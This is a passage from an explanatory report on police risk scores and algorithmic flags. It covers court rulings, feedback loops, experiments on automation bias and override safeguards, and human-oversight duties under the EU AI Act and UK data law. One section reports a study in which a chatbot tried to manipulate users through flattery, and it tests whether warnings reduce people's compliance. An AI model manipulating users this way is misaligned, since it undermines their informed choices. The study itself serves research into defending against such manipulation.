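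On 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never occurred and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. That is narrower than the headline of the firm's announcement, *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program*. The verdict doesn't settle whether deputies could have openly relied on the flag.

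The best argument that risk scores could help justify a stop is that courts already accept similar reasoning from human agents. For stops near the border, judges weigh eight factors, including usual traffic patterns, distance from the border and the agent's experience. The Fifth Circuit (1998), the federal appeals court covering Texas, took these factors from a 1975 Supreme Court case. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld a Border Patrol stop because the circumstances as a whole supported the agent's suspicion. If an agent may combine such facts by instinct, it is hard to see why a program that combined them more accurately should count for less.

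The opposing argument is that the facts have to point to this driver, whereas a score may show only that he resembles other people. Laperruque told 404 Media that "genuine probable cause cannot be synthetically generated". In an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit (2015) reversed a conviction because too many of the supposed grounds for suspicion could be normal, innocent conduct. Neither ruling concerned an algorithm, and the court did not publish either as precedent.

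That goes too far if it means that a score can never be evidence. A flag that was right 85 per cent of the time would be better evidence than many tips. But a flag that sounds accurate can be wrong most of the time. Suppose 100 of 100,000 cars carry contraband, and the software flags 80 of them along with 1 per cent of the others:

precision = 80 ÷ (80 + 999) = 7.4%

A flagged car would be 74 times as likely as the average car to carry contraband, yet more than nine searches in ten would find nothing. Courts have avoided naming a percentage that amounts to reasonable suspicion. They would at least need to know what share of flagged cars carry contraband to decide whether a flag is enough, and an agency that keeps that figure secret gives them little reason to accept the flag.

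Courts would also need to know what went into the flag. An agent might cite a flag, a short trip to the border and a rental car as three grounds for suspicion, even though the flag was based on the trip and the car. The officer making the stop may not know this. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that police may stop someone at another department's request without knowing the evidence, but only if that department has reasonable suspicion. Someone must therefore be able to explain the facts behind the flag.

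Laperruque describes an immigration officer who testified about using a program called ELITE to choose where to conduct a raid. ELITE rates how likely people are to be at an address. The officer didn't know what data the program's recommendations came from.

Courts also disagree about whether police may use the underlying data without a warrant. In January 2026, a federal court upheld a citywide network of plate readers in Norfolk, Virginia, a decision that Parsi criticises in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*. In October, a federal judge in Oklahoma became the first to rule that a search of the plate reader company Flock's network had violated a driver's constitutional rights, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026), Tokson sees a trend against the cameras. Bank records have had less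 protection since a 1976 Supreme Court decision, because customers have already shared the information with their bank. If a court finds that police obtained the data illegally, the case may fail even if the flag was accurate.

### How a stop raises the next score

When a score decides whom officers search, and the results then count towards the next score, an early difference between two people can grow by itself.

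Suppose Hale and another man, Reed, each have something illegal in the car one day in ten. Hale starts with 60 points and Reed with 30, only because Hale's score includes the assault conviction of another man with the same name. Police search anyone with at least 50 points ten times a year and everyone else twice. Each find adds 30 points, and existing points lose a third of their value every year. On average, police find something in Hale's car once a year and in Reed's once every five years.

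| Start of year | Hale's average score | Reed's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 70 | 26 |
| 3 | 77 | 23 |
| 4 | 81 | 22 |
| Eventually | 90 | 18 |

Hale ends up with five times Reed's score because police search him five times as often. Letting old points fade doesn't help, since new finds replace them. Removing the false conviction helps only if somebody does it early. In the first year, it would bring Hale down to 30 points and end the extra searches. By the start of the fourth year, the conviction accounts for only 9 of his 81 points, so removing it would leave him with 72 and the searches would continue.

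The effect is stronger if a stop raises someone's score even when officers find nothing. The points system that Brayne studied in Los Angeles added a point for every contact with police.

Border Patrol hasn't disclosed whether its algorithm learns from the results of stops, but its analysts can create a similar feedback loop. The analyst who flagged Olson had looked at his earlier arrests, and the next analyst to check him will find one more arrest on his record.

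Police could detect the problem by comparing finds per search instead of total finds. In the example, the rate is 10 per cent for both men. If Hale carried illegal goods more often than Reed, a larger share of his searches would turn up something. But this comparison requires a record of every search that found nothing and of what prompted it. Babb testified that in his reports on whisper stops he typically wrote only "subsequent to prior knowledge". An analyst reading them couldn't tell whether the knowledge came from an algorithm, an informant or another officer.

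## Safeguards in the display and the workflow

Reports with more detail than "subsequent to prior knowledge" would help police find mistakes afterwards. Forces can also try to prevent mistakes before officers act by changing what the screen shows, asking officers for their own view first, or making some recommendations harder to override. Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards on police, in very small groups.

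| Safeguard | Error it targets | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, with confidence and the age of the data | Over- and under-reliance | 12 retired officers, larger tests on the public |
| Judging before seeing the score | Over-reliance | Tests on the public and trainee teachers, police use planned |
| Questions about the officer's certainty | Hasty or biased choices | Five officers and nine students |
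| Extra conditions for overrides | Careless overrides | Already in use, evidence from courts and a child welfare hotline |
| Training and warnings | Over- and under-reliance | Tests on the public, proposals for police |
| Varied list order | Neglect of lower places | Fingerprint examiners |
| Random checks below the cut-off | Missed danger | Proposal only |
| Cases with planted errors | Hidden over-reliance | Radiologists |

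### Explanations that raised trust but not accuracy

An officer who knows why a program recommends something can consider whether the reason applies to the case. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025) tested whether knowing the reason helps people decide when to trust the program. The participants were 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience.

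Participants chose where on a map to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, they read invented police notes, picked a place, saw which place an AI assistant had picked and made a final choice. They had three minutes per round. One group got no explanation of the AI's choice, while the others got a text explanation, a diagram or both. The explanations listed the main factors and their weights, the AI's confidence and what it was unsure about. One diagram included a warning that the data on recent trends was nine months old.

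Officers who got both text and diagram explanations rated their trust in the AI at 61 on average, on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. But their decisions were no better. On average, officers chose the right place in four of the eight rounds, and lay participants in three. Explanations didn't make lay participants more accurate either, although those who saw a diagram found it useful. Twelve people wrote that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer.

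The 12 officers were split into four groups, so the difference in trust depends on about three people. The task also left explanations little room to help. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would be right in four rounds and the notes in five, and they indicated how well informed each source was. Someone who always followed the better-informed source, and tossed a coin when the two were equal, would have been right in 5.5 rounds on average. The officers could have done only a little better than they did, for example by following the notes every time.

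*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports better results from two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Full explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Partial explanations, meant to make people think for themselves, helped less. In these tasks, people could use the explanation to check the answer. Officers cannot check whether Hale will attack his partner within a year, so an explanation of his score can only help them check the facts behind it.

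### Facts, dates and confidence

Officers can check those facts only if they can see them. If the screen listed the assault conviction attributed to Hale, with its date and a link to the case file, a supervisor could quickly find out that the conviction belongs to another man.

The public record of Hampshire and Thames Valley Police's *DARAT* is unclear about how much supervisors would see. One passage says they would see the information about the case that went into the recommendation, but another mentions only the types of data. If they saw only the types, a label such as "previous violent offences" would not reveal the mistake about Hale.

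The developers also intend to restrict access to details of the model so that nobody can manipulate it. This concern is reasonable, because an officer who knows that one more "yes" would move a case up a level can answer "yes" to get that result. Showing officers the facts the model uses, but not their weights, would avoid much of this problem and still let them catch false records. It would take time, though, especially in a force where a single record takes several minutes to load.

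Experiments on showing a program's confidence have had disappointing results. In an earlier face recognition experiment, people saw a similarity percentage but didn't know the program's cut-off for a match. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, told 77 people that anything above 60 per cent counted as a match. In some cases the percentage was shown automatically, and in the rest people could ask for it. They asked only 13 per cent of the time, and their overall accuracy was no better. A comparison with another group suggested that people did better with just the program's answer.

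A percentage may be unhelpful because people can't tell from it what to check. A note such as "Last updated nine months ago" or the date of a conviction gives them something specific to check. But the Delft participants had no database to search, so that study doesn't establish whether dates help officers find errors.

### Judging before seeing the score

People who see a score first may adjust their judgement from that score instead of weighing the evidence for themselves. Psychologists call this **anchoring**. Software can prevent it by hiding the score until the officer has recorded a grade.

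In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues asked 150 Spanish volunteers to judge three defendants from witness statements. An AI assessment agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In this experiment and a second one, wrong advice made people's judgements less accurate, particularly if they saw it before judging. The order was bound to make some difference, because those who judged first did so without any advice.

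*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) compared trainee teachers in China who made their own judgment before seeing AI advice with others who did not. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations were good and half contained a planted error. After bad advice, the odds of a right final answer were 1.9 times as high among those who had judged first. After good advice, their odds were 0.82 times as high, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

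Whether judging first improves accuracy overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. Yan's article gives odds, so a calculation needs some invented starting figures. Suppose people who see the advice first are right 40 per cent of the time after bad advice and 80 per cent after good advice. Yan's estimates would change these figures to 56 and 77 per cent, a gain of 16 percentage points and a loss of 3.3:

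break-even share of bad advice = 3.3 ÷ (3.3 + 16) = 17%

Judging first would then help if more than about one in six recommendations were wrong. If the loss after good advice were as large as is consistent with Yan's data, judging first would help only if more than a third of recommendations were wrong.

Another option is to show the program's answer only when the officer disagrees with it. Kokje and colleagues tried this with 86 people, who decided whether two faces matched:

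| Errors as a share of all decisions | Answer shown with the faces | Answer shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the program's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

After a disagreement, people changed their minds in about 59 per cent of cases when the program was right, but in only 16 per cent when it was wrong. They could often tell whether the mistake was theirs or the program's. But when they had made the same mistake as the program, nothing prompted them to look again. This cancelled much of the gain, and the remaining difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

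Officers probably share more mistakes with their software than these people did, since both rely on police records and miss violence that nobody reported.

In a third experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could ask for the program's answer whenever they wanted. They asked in 27 per cent of cases, usually followed the advice, and were no more accurate overall than when they always saw it.

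DARAT's developers plan to show the score when the supervisor finalises the grade. Asking the supervisor for a provisional grade before showing the score would be a small change to the software, and West Yorkshire Police's developers intend something similar. If this took two minutes per incident, a supervisor with 40 incidents would spend 80 more minutes on grading. The force would learn what its supervisors would have decided without the score, but only if they read the file before entering a provisional grade.

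### Software that asks officers whether they are sure

Dutch police can search passers-by for weapons in areas that the authorities have declared a security risk. In a bachelor's thesis, *The Functional Preference of Policemen when Using a Reflection Machine*, Venhuizen (2022) tried out software that questions an officer's decision about whom to search.

Five police officers and nine students watched short clips of people on a square and decided whether to search one of them. The program then showed them a question about how certain they were, a statistic about the local population or information about their own earlier choices. They could then change their decision. Both groups found the questions about certainty most relevant and the population statistics least relevant. One student wrote that being questioned "shook me awake" to a personal bias. One officer said that his training had taught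 him not to stray far from his first thought.

The officers changed their minds at most four times in about 90 interventions by the program, and Venhuizen thinks one of those changes was a misunderstanding. The officers may have had good reasons for their decisions, or the questions may not have made them think. The experiment can't settle this, because nobody knew which people on the square should have been searched.

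One of the changes shows how a prompt can do harm. An officer had decided not to search someone who was walking down some stairs and had nothing noticeable about them. The program then displayed a message that 95 per cent of people with weapons in this population carried luggage, and the officer decided to search after all. But according to another message in the prototype, 90 per cent of all passers-by carried luggage. Venhuizen had told participants that 70 per cent of people there had a weapon, so luggage hardly changed the probability:

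0.70 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 74%

These figures were invented for the experiment, but real police statistics could mislead officers in the same way. A prompt that shows how common something is among offenders should also show how common it is among everyone else.

Demanding more effort doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for instance through flattery. Those who got no warning followed its suggestions 72 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those warned at the right moment. Another group also had to write a reply to the warning, but did not resist the manipulation detectably better than the group with no warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

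The same paper cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies, in which making people think harder failed to counteract a biased AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes more encouraging older research, in which people relied less on an AI when they had to consider why its suggestion might be wrong. Stricter versions of this requirement improved decisions more, but people found them less pleasant to use. Their unpleasantness could matter a lot in a police force, since officers in Greensboro largely ignored even a website that was easy to use.

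### Harder to lower than to raise

Some organisations allow overrides only under certain conditions. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, and staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to override a mandatory recommendation. These conditions discourage careless overrides, but they can also encourage over-reliance. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes ten minutes, a tired supervisor has a reason to accept it. A force could reduce this difference in effort by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where officers accept the recommendation.

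Requiring written reasons does little if a stock phrase is enough, as it was in Kentucky. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's finding that judges there changed their decisions in response to the risk tool but gradually returned to their earlier habits. A short trial could therefore overstate the effect of a new rule. *Man and machine* calls for longer studies of overrides.

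Hampshire and Thames Valley Police say that officers will probably need more evidence to lower DARAT's grade than to raise it. This rule targets missed danger, and its price is more false alarms. Take the earlier 1,000 incidents, of which 50 lead to serious violence. The software flags 100 incidents as high risk, including 30 of the 50. The supervisor tells dangerous files from harmless ones with a d′ of 1.5, and raises an unflagged case to high if its file looks at least as worrying as the average dangerous one. The results then depend on which flagged cases the supervisor may lower:

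| Flagged cases the supervisor may lower | Cases graded high | Dangerous cases among them | False alarms | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that look no worse than the average harmless case | 132 | 38.0 | 94 | 106 |
| Only those that look as safe as the safest sixth of harmless cases | 158 | 39.8 | 118 | 80 |
| None | 169 | 40.0 | 129 | 69 |

Asking for stronger evidence catches nearly two more dangerous cases and adds 24 false alarms, or about 13 for each additional dangerous case. That may be justified to prevent serious violence. Forbidding supervisors to lower grades at all, as Basque and Spanish police do, adds about 60 false alarms for each further dangerous case. If each high grade requires ten hours of protective work, the ban takes 370 more hours than the most lenient rule. Those hours could have been spent on the ten dangerous cases that all three rules miss.

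The calculation changes if supervisors can hardly tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, which seems to have been true of many officers in Manchester. About 30 in 100 of the flagged cases they lower would then be dangerous, the same share as among those they leave at high. Keeping one more dangerous case at high would add only 2.3 false alarms, so even a ban on lowering flagged cases could be reasonable. According to the DARAT record, the rule will depend on the model's accuracy, but it should also depend on the officers' accuracy.

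### Training and warnings

DARAT's developers worry that some officers will override the tool regardless of the evidence and that others will stop using their own discretion. They propose "good training" for both problems, covering what the model is good at, why, and what information it learned from. They had not designed this training when they published the record. Training that only raised or only lowered officers' trust in the tool would reduce one problem and worsen the other, so officers need to learn which scores are likely to be wrong.

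Briefing people in advance may not be enough. In *AI Watchdog*, some participants got a briefing about manipulative chatbots before they started. They were the best at flagging manipulative messages, but the study didn't show that they followed fewer of the chatbot's suggestions. Warnings during the conversation worked better. However, participants made their choices only after manipulative messages, so the warnings may have made them distrust good advice too.

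*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested a simpler method. Before using an AI system, some people learned what percentage of its recommendations were wrong, others what percentage were right, and a third group learned neither. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. In an earlier face recognition experiment, however, information about accuracy made no clear difference to how people handled errors.

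Incentives might also help. In *Bias in Algorithm‐Assisted Decision‐Making*, Li and Fan rewarded people for finding and correcting biased predictions, and this reduced bias in two experiments. Police forces may discourage such checks if they judge supervisors by how many cases they close, because checking a score takes time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding a system never harm anyone's career.

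*How behavioral science interventions can disrupt the cycle of bias*, by Dittmann, Dobson and Schweitzer, proposes training and nudges (small prompts that steer people without forcing them) for police. Officers would learn to deliberate more, ask for the other person's perspective and write detailed reports. The researchers have not yet tested this framework. *When the Cruiser Lights Come On*, by Hetey, Hamedani and colleagues (2024), describes interventions they developed in Oakland, California, to reduce racial disparities in vehicle stops. That work took place in a police department, but it concerned routine stops, not risk scores.

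### Looking further down the list

An officer working through a ranked list may run out of time or attention before the end, and may give too much weight to the name ranked first. Software could counter this by showing each officer the top 20 names in a different random order. Shuffling lists had mixed results with fingerprint examiners.

Shuffling also hides useful information if the first person is much more dangerous than the twentieth. Shuffling only people with nearly equal scores would be safer. The force could then compare how officers treated similar people at different places on the list, and find out whether position affects its own officers' decisions.

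Changing the order does not help people below the cut-off. A force could estimate how many dangerous cases the software misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases as carefully as the flagged ones. In the example of 1,000 incidents, 20 of the 900 unflagged ones lead to serious violence. A random sample of 50 would contain about one of these on average, and none about a third of the time. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 25 hours.

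These checks would help so few people that their main benefit is information. After 12 such samples, the force would have reviewed 600 cases, including about 13 dangerous ones, and could roughly estimate how many the software misses. The checks are also easier to defend than the hold-out group that worries DARAT's developers, because they give some people extra attention without taking any from others. But they can't fully replace a hold-out group, because they don't show what would have happened to flagged people without protection.

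Random selection is more intrusive when it decides whom police search. In Amsterdam, officers doing preventive searches stop every fifth passer-by. This rule prevents an officer's prejudice or bias in a program from affecting the choice, but it means searching people who have given no cause for suspicion. Even this simple rule needs supervision. Venhuizen cites Dutch ombudsmen who found that preventive searches weren't always random, and Amsterdam appointed 45 residents to watch the police carry them out.

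### Override rates and planted errors

Many systems record overrides automatically, so managers may be tempted to use the override rate to judge whether officers think for themselves. Prison officials in Catalonia disagree with the ratings of RisCanvi, a program that predicts reoffending, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign of excessive compliance, because only 18 per cent of inmates the program rates high risk reoffend.

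Officials may rely on RisCanvi too much, but the 18 and 3.2 per cent figures can't show that they do. As with VioGén, a prediction that doesn't come true isn't necessarily a mistake, and an 18 per cent risk may be well above that of other inmates. The 3.2 per cent covers all of the program's ratings, not just the high ones.

An override rate can also change when officers' judgement hasn't. In the example of rules for lowering a grade, overrides fell from 106 to 69 per 1,000 cases, although the supervisor read every file the same way. A manager who saw only those totals might think the supervisor had started to trust the software more.

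A better test is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

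*The extended hollowed mind* proposes measuring how often people correct planted errors, how long they spend checking and how good their sources are. A police force could take closed cases with known outcomes, change some of the scores and ask supervisors to assess all of them. It should leave most scores unchanged, because otherwise a supervisor who rejected every score would get full marks, and frequent errors may make people more careful than usual.

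Such a test measures a force more precisely than any one officer. If a supervisor catches ten of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be from about 27 to 73 per cent. If 50 supervisors together catch half of 200 errors, the range for the group would be roughly 43 to 57 per cent. Forces should not run the test on live cases, since a false "low" could leave a woman without protection.

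## What the law requires of the person who decides

European law will soon require police forces and software makers to guard against over-reliance on risk scores, though it doesn't explicitly require them to measure it. The main rules are in the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that regulates AI systems according to how much harm they could do. Data protection law separately limits which decisions police may leave to a program. Britain has its own version of that limit, which Parliament loosened in 2025.

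### The maker's duties and the force's duties

*Article 14* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, requires makers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. If Hale's risk level came from such a program, the maker would have to enable the supervisor to understand the program's limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that, to their knowledge, no earlier EU law mentioned a cognitive bias by name.

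The police force has its own duties under *Article 26*, in the same European Commission text. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the program and suspend its use if there is reason to think the program endangers people's health, safety or rights.

The force has to keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a tool that predicts violence over a year, because the force could delete the record of a grade before anyone knew whether the grade was right. The Act also requires the period to suit the program's purpose, so a force could reasonably conclude that it has to keep the logs longer.

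Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act gives the duty about automation bias to the maker alone. The maker controls the screen and the instructions, but the force controls workload, shifts and most of the training. Even if the maker adds a warning about over-reliance to the screen, a supervisor with 40 incidents to grade before morning might accept every risk level without checking it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the force's duty to provide training and support as covering automation bias. This is a sensible reading, but Article 26, which sets out that duty, doesn't mention automation bias.

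Article 14 is also hard to reconcile with the Basque and Spanish rules that stop officers from lowering a risk level. It requires that overseers be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", but only "as appropriate and proportionate". The Spanish interior ministry could argue that letting officers raise the level but not lower it is proportionate because it protects women, and that officers can correct a false answer on the form. But an officer who thinks the program gives too much weight to a true answer still could not lower the level.

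### Which police tools count as high-risk

The duties apply only to high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which police tools the Commission considers high-risk, and its *Law Enforcement* page lists examples. The guidelines aren't strictly binding, but they will influence regulators, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

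| What the program does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Reads number plates to find particular vehicles | No |
| Predicts where burglaries will happen, without naming people | No |
| Links similar crimes to one another | No |
| Sorts old convictions and reports into a case file | No, because this only prepares for an assessment |
| Scores a victim's risk of domestic violence | Yes |
| Scores a detained suspect's risk of reoffending | Yes |

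The high-risk class roughly covers composite scores but not single alerts. It would include Hale's score, his place on the list and the recommended grade, but not the match on his number plate. A maker can sometimes exempt its program by showing that it does only a narrow procedural task or preparatory work. The Commission says that assigning a score or ranking is likely to go beyond a narrow procedural task, and that a specific recommendation on a case is more than preparation. Programs that profile people can't use these exemptions.

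A program also stays in the same class when a supervisor signs off every grade, so a force can't use the sign-off to claim that the program is harmless. One reason, which the European Commission acknowledges in its discussion of victims, is that police may withhold protection if they rely too much on a program that underestimates the danger.

Laux and Ruschemeier worry that the exemptions leave a gap, because makers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and people may still defer to a program that merely "supports" a decision. The rule on profiling closes most of that gap for scores about individuals. The definition of AI may leave a more serious one. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. A random forest like DARAT would clearly be AI, but the Basque form, which adds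 up points that its developers fixed in advance, might not be. Yet the officer sees a coloured band in both cases, and nothing in the experiments suggests that people defer less to a simple sum.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as police scores, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 unless the design changes significantly, according to the amended wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. VioGén could therefore run for more than three years without meeting these duties. But Spain has revised it several times, and a major revision after December 2027 would bring the date forward.

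### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

One part of the Act already applies, and it bans anyone from using AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their behaviour.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The ban also exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. According to the Commission, this condition is met when the person is already under reasonable suspicion.

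The Commission applies this generously. One of its examples is a program that scores young suspects in police detention for their risk of reoffending. It considers the program high-risk but lawful, because the detention is connected with verifiable facts about a crime. But those facts concern the crime the suspect may already have committed, while the score predicts a future one. On this reading, police could score almost anyone they have grounds to suspect of something. That would include Hale, since his partner has just reported a threat.

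Chicago's first list would be harder to defend under these rules. It scored people based on who had been arrested with them. A shared arrest is a verifiable fact, but it may have nothing to do with any shooting the person might commit. The department could reply that the list predicted who would be murdered, and that the ban covers only predictions of offending.

The draft is confusing about scores based only on past offences, like the one in Cambridgeshire. It first excludes them from the high-risk category for predicting reoffending, but then says that a program belongs in that category if it assesses past criminal behaviour. Such a score would probably count as high-risk anyway, because the Act separately lists profiling people during criminal investigations.

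### When the score is already the decision

The Law Enforcement Directive, an EU law of 2016, governs how police handle personal data. Its Article 11 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorise such decisions but must then provide safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene.

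The rules on automated decisions may apply to risk scores even though an officer nearly always makes the final decision, because of a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about them. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would have had no duty to explain it.

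Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can be automated even when the person responsible has real power to decide differently. They add that a force could comply fully with the AI Act, with trained officers who know about automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

It is unsettled whether a police risk level could meet the SCHUFA test. The Court was interpreting the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which doesn't cover police work against crime. But the directive's wording is close enough to the GDPR's that a court could read it the same way.

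A high agreement rate doesn't prove that officers defer to a score. Spain's 95 per cent rate would still be the obvious evidence that officers draw strongly on VioGén, and the Court relied on similar evidence, a German court's finding that lenders refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. But a court that relied on the agreement rate alone would treat careful officers the same way as careless ones.

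The one-way rule is better evidence. When VioGén rates a woman as high risk, the officer must keep at least that level, which brings compulsory measures, including some checks on the man's movements. Human judgement can then lower the result only through the answers on the form. The ministry could still argue that those answers are human judgement, but that argument would be weaker for a program that takes its inputs straight from police databases.

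The score must also affect the person seriously. An extra phone call to a victim wouldn't be enough, but regular checks on a man's movements might be, and so might a woman's loss of patrols because the program rated her risk too low. The case of Stefany González Escarraman is closest to the facts of SCHUFA, because the judge who refused her a restraining order cited the risk level. But the judge also gave another reason, so it isn't clear how strongly the level influenced the refusal. Greensboro's list would clearly fail the test, because patrol officers hardly looked at it.

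The state might be able to meet the test and keep using risk levels, but it would need a law that authorised them and gave people a way to reach a human who could reconsider.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

British police used to have much the same rule as Article 11. They could not make a significant decision about someone by automated means alone unless a law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows such decisions by default, as long as police tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and arrange for a human to intervene. Police can skip these steps if following them would, for example, harm an investigation, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

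The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Criminal records aren't in this category, but the DASH questionnaire asks about the abuser's mental health, so the rule might apply to a tool that uses the answers.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act sets no minimum time or effort, although ministers can make regulations on what counts. The involvement is surely meaningful if Hale's supervisor opens the file, finds the other man's conviction and has the authority to change the grade. It probably isn't if the supervisor accepted 40 grades in 20 minutes, and most real cases will fall somewhere between these two.

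The definition also doesn't cover the most automated part of a ranked list, which is the exclusion of people below the cutoff. In London's V100 scheme, nobody looks at the roughly 34,900 suspects ranked below the top hundred. Exclusion does a suspect no harm, so he has nothing to contest. It may harm a woman he later attacks, but the Act protects people against adverse decisions about themselves, and this decision was about him.

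Police guidance goes further than the law but is less binding on forces. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes the British approach as mostly voluntary. The National Police Chiefs' Council's *AI Playbook for Policing* advises forces to work out which groups a tool could affect differently and to include racial disparities in their evaluations. It gives little guidance on how to do this, and forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

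Central government departments have to publish records of the algorithms they use. Police forces don't, and by 2025 they had published only two. Forces have also been slow to follow the College of Policing's 2022 recommendation to replace DASH, a domestic abuse questionnaire, with one that predicts better. In August 2025, 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH.

### A task that people do badly

All these rules rely on people to notice when a program is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight they require. Green adds that oversight rules make things worse by making faulty programs look safe. An agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the human who checks it, and blame that human when something goes wrong.

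Much of the evidence about police supports the first claim. Colombian captains disregarded a correction they needed, and officers in Manchester predicted serious violence barely better than chance. But the hotline staff in Pennsylvania, who had their own sources of information, noticed many faulty scores. Green's objection is therefore strongest against rules that name someone as the decision-maker without giving that person time or information.

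The law could require evidence that oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, so a leaflet about automation bias shouldn't be enough if officers keep accepting wrong scores. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments.

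Proving a violation after a tragedy would be difficult, because it is hard to tell from a single decision why a person made it. Suppose that a supervisor who reads every file accepts 30 per cent of wrong scores, and one who never reads them accepts 95 per cent. If both kinds of supervisor are equally common, a supervisor who accepts one wrong score has a 76 per cent chance of being the kind who never reads the files. If the supervisor accepts wrong scores in five unrelated cases, the chance is over 99 per cent.

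Courts usually see only one case, and they may not know whether the score was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine what officers had been told about over-reliance and check the logs for suspiciously fast decisions. Because of the cost, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers will require experiments for every high-risk system. The cost seems bearable for a national police tool, since every station that uses it could learn from one test with planted errors.

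The AI Act also names only one possible error, automation bias. A maker worried about it could design a screen that encourages officers to reject the program's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this, preferring human mistakes to machine control. That preference would be dangerous in domestic abuse cases, because a supervisor who wrongly rejects a "high" grade may leave a woman without protection. Article 14's requirement that people interpret the output correctly could cover under-reliance, but the Act doesn't name under-reliance or selective adherence.

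Green would instead place the main responsibility on institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its oversight plan works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the plan, as *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* also explains. West Midlands Police already have a modest version of this in their ethics committee, whose questions kept the force's forecasting model out of use in 2023. Institutional review can stop a bad tool before any officer has to catch its mistakes, but forces would still need someone to check that each score belongs to the right person.

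### Thirty people and thirteen uses of AI

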